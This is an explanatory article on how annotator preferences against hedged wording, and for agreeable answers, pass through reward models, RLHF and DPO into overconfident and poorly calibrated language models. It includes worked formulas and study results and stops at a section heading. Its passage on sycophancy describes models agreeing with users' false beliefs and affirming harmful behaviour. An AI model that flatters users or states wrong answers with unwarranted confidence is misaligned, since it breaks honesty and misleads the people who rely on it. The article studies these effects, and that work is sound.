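# How Annotator Biases in Preference Data Shape AI Model Confidence

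## Preference labels, reward models and calibration

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know by predicting the next word in huge quantities of text. Later training strongly shapes how they answer questions, and part of it relies on human judgment. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. The best-known version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects how sure a chatbot sounds as well as how polite or thorough it is.

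Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Kazakhstan. One answer is "I'm not sure, but I think it's Astana." The other is "It's definitely Almaty, the country's largest city." Astana is right; Almaty stopped being the capital in 1997. An annotator, a person paid or asked to judge model answers, has to pick one. She will pick Astana if she looks it up. But if she has forty more pairs to judge and only vaguely remembers that Almaty is important, she may pick the second answer because it sounds more knowledgeable. The training data record only her choice, called a preference label, which doesn't show whether she chose the answer for its accuracy or its tone.

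A hedge is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". A strengthener, such as "definitely", expresses certainty. A plain statement, such as "The capital is Astana", contains neither. Annotators tend to mark down answers that contain hedges.

### From a comparison to a label

The modern method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

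OpenAI applied the idea to general question answering with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 prompts in this part of the project yielded many more than 33,000 labels. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons.

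Some interfaces record how strongly an annotator prefers one answer, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a direction. But developers usually reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so slight and strong preferences look the same. His chapter on the subject, *Preference Data*, also points out that the label only records which answer the annotator found better, and that every answer on offer may be wrong.

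### From labels to a reward model

Developers can't pay people to judge every answer a model writes during training, so they train a reward model to score the answers instead. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which normally produces next-word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If strength is e^r, where r is the score, the Bradley-Terry model becomes:

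P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction because only the difference matters. The formula can also estimate the score gap from annotators' choices. If three in four annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points.

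Training adjusts the reward model until the labels it has seen look as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the annotator picked Almaty, but the half-trained reward model scores Astana two points higher. The formula gives her choice a probability of 12%, and the loss is 2.13. Training then raises Almaty's score and lowers Astana's. If Almaty had already led by two points, the loss would have been 0.13 and the scores would hardly have changed.

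That loss does not depend on whether the chosen answer is true. Accuracy raises the score only to the extent that annotators reward it, and any other trait that recurs in chosen answers raises the score too. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert lists the factors reflected in a single score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and the interface they used.

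### From a reward model to a trained model

The language model enters this stage after fine-tuning on example answers (for InstructGPT, about 13,000 prompts' worth). It now writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective has two parts:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

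Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. It averages, over the trained model's own answers, the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities. An answer ten times as probable as before contributes about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a low β allows more optimisation pressure towards high reward.

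The penalty limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, because the reward model learned from answers close to the starting model's and its scores are less reliable for answers that differ more. Without the penalty, training can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for moving. If the scores favour assertive wording, the model can still raise its reward by using more of it, and a small bias in the labels can grow during training.

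Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels without training a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that at the optimum of the objective above, an answer's reward equals β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, plus a term shared by every answer to the same prompt. The shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, so developers can put the probability ratios directly into the loss and make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. An annotator who picks the Almaty answer for its tone has the same kind of influence under either method.

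In real projects, developers repeat these steps, updating the preference data and the reward models each round, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Annotators in later rounds may therefore compare answers from a model that earlier labels have already shaped.

### Three kinds of confidence

"The model is confident" can mean several things, and studies that use the same word often measure different ones.

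Internal confidence comes from the probabilities a model computes for each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces next. Researchers may take the probability of a single answer token, multiply the probabilities along the whole answer, or correct that product for length. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in its text, either as a number, such as "80%", or through words that hedge or strengthen a claim. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, for example, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prompt models for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer.

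Wording is the hardest of these to measure. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) converts phrases into probabilities using a meta-analysis of how people read 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) objects to fixed numbers because readers and languages differ, and gives each phrase a spread of probabilities instead. An answer can also convey confidence without a marker word. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work that counts details, backstory and claims of expertise as implicit markers. In the Almaty answer, "the country's largest city" is a true but irrelevant detail that makes the error sound informed. A model can also decline to answer, which *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) studies as another way of expressing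 uncertainty.

These measures can give different results for the same model. In the multilingual study, stated numbers matched accuracy less closely than hedging words, token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers did. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one earlier study in which stated scores beat sampled probabilities and another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. It also shows that which measure does better can change with the measuring procedure, even when the answers stay fixed. So a finding about one kind of confidence needs checking before it is applied to another.

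Annotators see a response's wording and any number it states, but not the model's token probabilities. Their choices can therefore reward a confident tone directly, but can affect the model's internal confidence only through how training changes the whole model.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out, the procedure is to sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

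ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, a model gives 60 with 95% confidence and gets 42 of them right (70%). It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%).

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
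| 60% | 40 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Total | 100 | 64% | | | **0.17** |

On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 17 percentage points. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), researchers prefer expected calibration error (ECE) to a plain sum of the gaps because ECE weights each bin by its number of answers, so a bin of three answers counts less than a bin of three hundred.

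ECE ignores the direction of errors, so a model that is underconfident by 25 points scores the same as one that is overconfident by 25. It also depends on the binning, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. If 85% of the 60%-confidence answers in the example were right, the ECE would be 0.25 with two bins. With a single bin, the overconfidence and underconfidence would mostly cancel, leaving 0.05. A model that assigned 64% confidence to every one of the original 100 answers would have a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

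Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, but an annotator judges one pair at a time. She can check that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan, but she can't tell from a single answer whether "I'm not sure" was warranted, because that depends on how often the model is right when it expresses that doubt. Even careful labels on accuracy therefore carry little direct information about calibration.

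### Random and systematic label error

Annotators make mistakes of two kinds, and only one of them is much of a threat here.

Random label errors, such as when an annotator misreads the screen and clicks the wrong answer, don't consistently favor one kind of answer. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests learning methods on simulated annotators, simulates these errors by flipping a label with a fixed probability. Christiano and colleagues accounted for them in the reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

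Systematic label errors lean the same way whenever some feature is present. OpenAI's InstructGPT project is a likely case. Its instructions told contractors to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting the limits of what one knows, and the finished model hedged on questions that had a fairly clear answer. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the instruction as a suspected but untested cause. Most of the later evidence concerns the opposite tendency, so instructions may be able to push the errors in either direction.

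Random and systematic labeling errors have different effects on a reward model. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, each with a hedged answer and an assertive one, the hedged answer should win exactly half. If annotators mislabel 10% of the pairs at random, hedged answers lose about 50 wins they should have had and gain about 50 they shouldn't, so they still win about 500. If annotators instead mislabel 10% of only the pairs that the hedged answer should win, hedged answers win 450, and their share stays at 45% even with 100,000 pairs. Random errors blur real differences in quality, but developers can recover those differences by collecting more data. When the errors are systematic, more data only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong preference.

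### Human labels in 2026

Human preference labels are now one training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on automatically checked rewards, where a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. If the question were the capital of Kazakhstan, a checker that tests only for correctness would pass "Astana" and fail "Almaty" whatever the tone. In other areas, a second language model often compares the responses instead of a person. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for an AI-written one.

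Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias", while AI-written labels are low-noise and high-bias. For confidence, "low-bias" is fair at most as a comparison with AI judges. Lambert's own chapter on preference data warns that annotators' habits, including a preference for agreement and long answers, pass easily into the final model. Replacing the annotator with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem, because the judge can have its own biases.

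Lambert concludes that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data and companies still treat good human data as a major advantage. Preference training also remains the stage that deals largely with style, where no program can check the answer, and how confident a reply should sound is mostly a question of this kind. The public does not know how much of the data behind the leading models comes from people. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no developer has released an open model with its full human preference data and an explanation of how the data were collected.

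## How confident wording sways annotators and readers

Researchers have studied how annotators respond to confident and hedged wording by changing the tone of answers and comparing the ratings, and by counting hedges in the answers annotators chose and rejected. Other experiments have tested readers, who later have to decide whether to believe an answer. Both groups penalize expressions of doubt more reliably than they reward expressions of certainty, but a confident tone does make them more likely to accept wrong answers.

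### What an overall score leaves out

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what influences the single score that annotators give an answer. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models, added human-written versions, and split the judging between two groups of crowdworkers. One group rated each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked the presence or absence of ten types of error, including factual mistakes, misstatements of what the prompt said, self-contradiction, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests.

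The annotators who checked for errors had to be separate from those who gave overall scores, because looking for errors changes how people rate. When the error-checkers also gave overall scores, their scores tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did. An annotator who only picks the better of two answers is much like someone giving an overall score without a checklist.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusing a request lowered it the most. Factual mistakes and misstatements of the prompt also lowered it, but by much less. Four error types had no measurable effect, but they were so rare (under 1% of answers) that the experiment can't show whether raters mind them.

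A small penalty for factual mistakes could mean that raters don't care much about facts, or that they don't notice when facts are wrong. A check built into the experiment suggests that failing to notice is at least part of the reason. Some pairs contained an answer to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, which shows they were paying attention. But the error-checkers also reported more factual mistakes in misplaced answers, although moving an answer doesn't make its facts less true and they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it affect their other judgments. If so, raters should miss more mistakes in answers that make a good impression, which an answer can easily do by sounding knowledgeable.

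### Errors in an assertive tone

To test tone directly, the researchers gave the models instructions that the annotators never saw. They told the model to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well, or cautiously and uncertainly, as if it didn't. Two other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers again checked for errors, and a third group scored how assertive each answer was. Because a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model actually makes, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

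The table gives the share of answers in which each group found an error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Misstated prompt, crowdworkers | Misstated prompt, authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

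Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, although the authors found the most errors there. Crowdworkers flagged about one assertive answer in 45, while the authors found a mistake in about one in four.

These figures are rough. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five versions of the instructions, each version had about 60, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only a handful of answers. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The authors were checking their own hypothesis, and they concede that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. I would not rely on the exact order of the true error rates, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for any of these problems to explain away.

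The crowdworkers also had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, they spent less than three minutes checking both answers for every type of error on the list.

A later experiment found a similar effect among ordinary readers. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each of a model's step-by-step reasoning about a moral scenario, in hedged, neutral or confident wording. In many examples the researchers had planted an error, such as a skipped step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Confident wording cut the odds that a person reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. By that estimate, if half of readers reported an error in neutral wording, about 38% would report it in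 confident wording. Some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, because the estimate includes error-free reasoning, in which 15.5% of people also reported an error.

Confident wording did not detectably change how much people agreed with the model's verdict or said they trusted it. A survey that asked only about trust would therefore have missed its effect on other measures.

### A penalty on doubt or a reward for certainty?

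Raters may also like assertive answers more, which is different from missing errors in them. Hosking and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They note that the cause could run either way, since people may also hear a good answer as assertive. This is more likely because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a persuasive answer may well be a better one. Refusals could also inflate the correlation, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and raters rated refusals much lower.

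The average scores for each instruction are more informative. Assertive answers scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones, while cautious answers scored lowest. Expressing doubt therefore reduced liking more than assertiveness increased it.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, reached a similar conclusion from existing preference data. They read through model answers, listed 105 hedging expressions and 76 strengthening ones, and searched for them in four public datasets.

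| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Zhou and colleagues expected to find more strengtheners in the chosen texts, but found slightly fewer. When the two texts in a pair used different kinds of wording, annotators chose hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty. However, annotators also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. The data therefore fit a slightly different description at least as well, which is that annotators like plain statements best and dislike strengtheners such as "definitely" almost as much as hedges such as "maybe".

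The penalty for hedging is small but systematic. In 10,000 pairs, about 447 chosen texts and 502 rejected ones would contain a hedge. If no pair had hedges in both texts, annotators would choose the hedged text in 47% of the pairs that contained one.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues searched for set phrases, whereas the hidden instructions in the earlier experiment changed the whole manner of an answer, and a model can sound authoritative without writing "definitely". Both papers suggest mainly that people like answers less when they express doubt. Sounding certain helped answers in error-checking, where crowdworkers missed more mistakes in assertive answers than in ordinary ones. An annotator comparing the two answers about Kazakhstan could make both errors, marking down the Astana answer for "I'm not sure" and failing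 to notice that Almaty is wrong.

The dataset counts have serious limits, though, because hedged answers may simply be worse. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and those with strengtheners 53%. An annotator who ignored tone and always picked the more accurate answer would also reject more hedged answers, so the counts alone don't show that annotators dislike doubt. The tone experiment is better evidence, because the cautious answers got the lowest ratings even though the researchers found the fewest factual errors in them, but those answers may also have been less useful.

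It is also unclear how much of the data reflects human judgment. Two of the four datasets come from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Zhou and colleagues count the fourth, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", as human-annotated but don't say who or what produced its labels. If a rule or a model did, that part of the count is not evidence about annotators. The search is also crude, since "maybe" in a summary, for instance, may convey the original writer's doubt and not the model's. Still, a reward model trained on these four datasets also gave hedges its lowest scores.

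Hosking and colleagues found a hint that RLHF on such preferences might make models sound more assertive. At a given quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which had gone through RLHF, sounded the most assertive of the models they tested. Cohere's Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF, sounded the least assertive. They call the result preliminary, which seems right, since the models also differed in size and training data, and two of the three authors worked at Cohere.

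### Readers hear a plain statement as a confident one

If annotators mainly penalize expressions of doubt, a model can satisfy them by dropping its hedges, without adding words like "definitely". The second half of Zhou and colleagues' paper suggests that dropping hedges can still do harm.

Researchers invented a trivia game with an AI assistant called Marvin. In the first version, 25 people saw questions about the capitals of obscure countries, along with only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's...". They had to decide whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Participants relied on Marvin 89% of the time when confident wording strengthened the opening, 86% when the opening was plain, and just under 10% when it was hedged. Compared with plain openings, strengtheners raised reliance by about three percentage points, while hedges lowered it by more than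 75.

Between the extremes, small changes in wording made a large difference to reliance, which was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% for "Maybe it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 64% for "I believe it's". With 25 people, each person accounts for four percentage points, so the figures are imprecise. Still, these readers relied more often on "I believe" than on "I think", though many writers use the two interchangeably.

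In the other versions, participants saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each of 50 rounds whether it was right. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, usually because they named a country's largest city instead of its capital, as with Almaty. Each version had 25 new participants.

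When Marvin hedged only his wrong answers and used confident wording only for his right ones, people made the correct decision 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, he gave five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, then matched his wording to his accuracy for the remaining 30. People made the correct decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. They also misread his hedges more often, relying on 9% of his hedged answers, compared with 3% in the control setting, even though every hedged answer was wrong.

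Early underconfidence did no such lasting damage in this game. When Marvin hedged five correct answers instead, people did worse at first (66%) but reached 98% once his wording was accurate. Yet annotators are quicker to punish underconfidence than overconfidence. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also warns that lost trust can be hard to recover.

The game was artificial. The participants were all in the United States, their pay didn't depend on their score, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless players. They also chose questions that people were unlikely to be able to answer, so participants had almost nothing but the wording to judge by. Someone who knows a little about the subject would probably rely on the wording less.

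### The same hedge in another language

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar trivia task with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in that language and 30 in English, so differences between, say, typical Japanese and American participants can't explain the results.

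Reliance on strengtheners was 55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 89% in the Marvin game. These percentages depend heavily on who takes part and which phrases they see.

GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models tested, used weak, doubtful wording in 59% of its Japanese answers. This may not make Japanese readers safer from overconfidence, because participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, and readers seem to discount it accordingly.

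Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying how often people rely on confidently worded answers by how often those answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. This assumption is reasonable for hard trivia when readers see only the opening words, but less so for subjects they know.

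The counts of hedges in preference data covered only English. If readers of Japanese discount hedges, annotators working in Japanese may penalise them less, but the experiment didn't test annotators.

### Detail, moderation and trust

Some researchers have found that moderate confidence works best, but the details are less encouraging for anyone hoping to train models to admit doubt.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly 304 people believed a series of claims, some factual and some matters of opinion, before and after they saw an AI response to each. The responses varied in confidence and in how many facts, statistics and citations they contained. On a 100-point scale, people moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after low-confidence responses, 15.6 after medium and 13.2 after high. Medium-confidence responses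 also made people more likely to switch sides than low-confidence ones did, but high-confidence responses showed no clear advantage on that measure.

In this experiment, "medium confidence" meant a plain statement. The result therefore matches the preference data, where plain texts beat both hedged and strengthened ones, and doesn't show that mild hedging is persuasive.

Detail independently made people more likely to switch sides. That is reasonable if the detail is relevant, but it also helps explain the appeal of "the country's largest city" in the Almaty answer. The AI was always right about the factual claims in this experiment, so hedging on them made people less likely to accept the truth. Across both kinds of claim, people moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of low-confidence trials, compared with 17.6% of medium-confidence trials.

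The most direct evidence that moderate uncertainty can please users comes from Xu, Song and Lee (2025), whom Wu and colleagues cite. In their experiment, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a language model. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than either high or low uncertainty, whether or not the model's advice was accurate. But here too the medium condition used plain text, so the experiment may show only that people dislike both extremes.

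Expressing strong doubt does seem to hurt ratings. In *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), a Chinese experiment on the "dual effects" of expressing uncertainty, 547 people discussed a controversial scientific topic with a chatbot. Highly uncertain statements lowered their trust in the content and its source, but also led to longer conversations with more turns, which the researchers interpret as a search for more information. A preference label would probably reflect the lower trust but not the desire to learn more.

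### Putting hedges on the right answers

A hedge is useful only if it helps readers tell wrong answers from right ones. UC Irvine (2025) reported that adding uncertainty phrases can help users gauge accuracy. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedged answers to medical questions on 404 people, but later papers describe the results differently. Wu and colleagues report that first-person hedges in that study reduced reliance on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, report that the hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

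Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment shows how both outcomes are possible. They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it out and place it. The person describing the piece can't see the AI's board. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages and said whether they would accept each move or step in.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
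| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. An exact description of the piece helped considerably, and adding hedges to wrong moves then cut acceptance of those moves from 57% to 36%, while barely reducing acceptance of right ones. The researchers hedged only about half of the wrong moves, so hedging all of them might have helped more. But they could target the hedges this accurately only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

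A real system has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty. When the researchers added hedges wherever the model's reported uncertainty was high, acceptance of wrong moves fell by only seven points, while acceptance of right moves fell by almost 19, so people would have done better with no hedges. They noticed the hedges, rating the AI about equally unconfident in both hedged versions, but the hedges were in the wrong places. The test was harsh because, on these particular moves, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong.

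Annotators who have seen many badly placed hedges may have good reason to dislike them, since such hedges make an answer less useful without making it safer. But a preference label penalises well-placed hedges in the same way.

### Answers that agree with the user

Annotators also tend to favour answers that agree with the user, a habit researchers call sycophancy when a model picks it up. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found this tendency in human preference data. Their study also found, as Hosking and colleagues note, that optimising a model for such preferences can sacrifice truthfulness. This bias and the preference for confident wording can reinforce each other. If a user writes that she is fairly sure Kazakhstan's capital is Almaty, a model can agree with her without hedging. A correction is already unwelcome, and hedging it gives her another reason to reject it. Annotators who write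 their own prompts are choosing between answers that may agree or disagree with their own opinions.

An AI's agreement can also make readers more confident, however the answer is worded. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes research on chatbots that affirmed users' behaviour in personal disputes, even when that behaviour was harmful or illegal. Users became less empathetic and more convinced they were right, but still preferred the agreeable AI.

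## How a tilt in the labels becomes a tilt in the model

In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues searched, hedged texts won roughly 47% of the pairs that contained one, slightly less than half. Reinforcement learning doesn't reproduce annotators' preferences in proportion, so a model trained on labels like these can lose most of its hedges. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a feature of answers more common. They measured only agreement with users' false beliefs. Their central theorem covers any feature that researchers can score within fixed limits, including hedging, but applying it to confidence is an inference they did not test.

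### Reweighting the starting model

RLHF favours high reward and penalises divergence from the starting model, with the coefficient β as the price of divergence. An ideal training run, one that finds the best possible trade-off, has an exact result:

new probability = old probability × e^(k × reward) ÷ Z, where k = 1/β

Z is the average of e^(k × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The number k measures optimisation pressure. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for k, so a high β in their paper means strong pressure, the reverse of the usual convention.)

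Ideal training therefore only reweights the answers the starting model could already give. It multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with reward. If one answer scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 at k = 1 and 148 at k = 5.

For any feature, such as whether an answer contains a hedge, Shapira and colleagues prove that

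change in the feature's average = covariance(feature, e^(k × reward)) ÷ Z

where the covariance runs over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers with the feature tend to have above-average weights. The feature becomes more common exactly when that is so.

Under weak pressure, e^(k × reward) is close to 1 + k × reward. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula then shrinks to

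change in share ≈ k × s × (1 − s) × reward gap

Here, s is the share of starting answers with the feature, and the reward gap is the average reward of those answers minus that of the rest. Everything else on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of the reward gap determines the direction of the change.

Best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, works the same way but with different weights. Each answer's weight is its reward percentile, as a fraction, raised to the power N − 1. With 16 samples, an answer at the 90th percentile is about 6,700 times as likely to be selected as an equally probable answer at the median. Because only rank matters, even a tiny reward advantage counts if the answers differ little in other ways.

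### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

Optimisation can exploit a reward gap between answers with a feature, such as hedging, and answers without it only if that gap already exists. In RLHF, the gap comes from the labels, specifically those on mixed pairs, where one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. A comparison between two hedged answers gives no direct evidence about whether annotators prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

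Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs in a single number, the mixed-pair bias statistic. For each possible mixed pair, they convert the probability P that annotators prefer the answer with the feature to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). They then average the log-odds over all mixed pairs, weighting each answer by how often the starting model gives it. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and labels are unlimited, this statistic equals the reward gap.

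The statistic averages log-odds, not win rates, so a type of answer can win most of its comparisons and still have a negative average. In a hypothetical set of medical answers, the hedged ones are all equally good. Nine in ten plain answers beat a hedged answer 60% of the time, for log-odds of +0.41. The tenth states a dangerous dose as fact and wins only 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.60. Plain answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that even a win rate arbitrarily close to 100% doesn't guarantee a positive gap. A count like Zhou and colleagues' therefore can't establish which way training will push the model.

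### A worked example for hedging

Suppose, as an illustration, that plain answers beat otherwise equal hedged ones 55% of the time, and that the starting model hedges in 30% of its answers. Every pair of one plain and one hedged answer then has the same log-odds, so the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 in favour of plain answers. The table shows how often the model would hedge after ideal training, both in this case and in a milder one where plain answers win 53% of the time, which is about the size of the lean in the preference data.

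| Pressure k | Penalty β | Hedged answers if plain ones win 55% | Hedged answers if plain ones win 53% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13.6% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.4% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.8% | 3.7% |

In the 55% case, the odds of a hedge shrink by a factor of 2.7 at k = 5 and by a factor of 55 at k = 20. The weak-pressure formula is close at k = 1, where it predicts a fall of 4.2 percentage points and the exact fall is 4.0. At k = 20 it predicts an impossible fall of 84 points from a starting share of 30%.

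The penalty does little to stop this because dropping hedges changes the model's answers only slightly overall. Going from 30% hedged answers to 0.8% raises the average reward by 0.059 and adds only 0.32 of KL divergence, since most answers were plain to begin with. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.016, just over a quarter of the gain. At β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.064, which is more than the gain, so ideal training stops before hedging falls that far.

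Other influences on the reward, such as accuracy and format, don't protect hedges either if they are unrelated to hedging, because their weights cancel and the percentages stay the same. But Zhou and colleagues found that real hedges are associated with lower accuracy, so part of any real gap would be justified.

Pressures of this size are normal. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put typical penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so k is between 10 and 100. They derive the same optimum in another form, in which the new probability of each of two answers is proportional to its old probability times the kth power of the share of people who prefer it. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, a penalty of β = 0.1 (k = 10) turns an 80/20 split among annotators into 99.9999% against 0.0001%.

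This arithmetic also affects what a model answers. If 60% of annotators picked Almaty over Astana, and the starting model was evenly split, ideal training at k = 10 would produce Almaty 98% of the time. The model's internal confidence would then reflect the size of the majority and the strength of training, and have little to do with the chance of being right. Slocum and colleagues expect poor calibration for this reason. They also consider the sharpening useful when annotators disagree through random error, because it then works like a majority vote. It can't help when most annotators make the same mistake.

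Real training runs fall short of the ideal because developers stop them early and a model can't adjust the probability of every answer separately. The scale of the rewards also matters, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The table shows where training is heading, though a given run may stop well short of that.

### Why more annotators don't help

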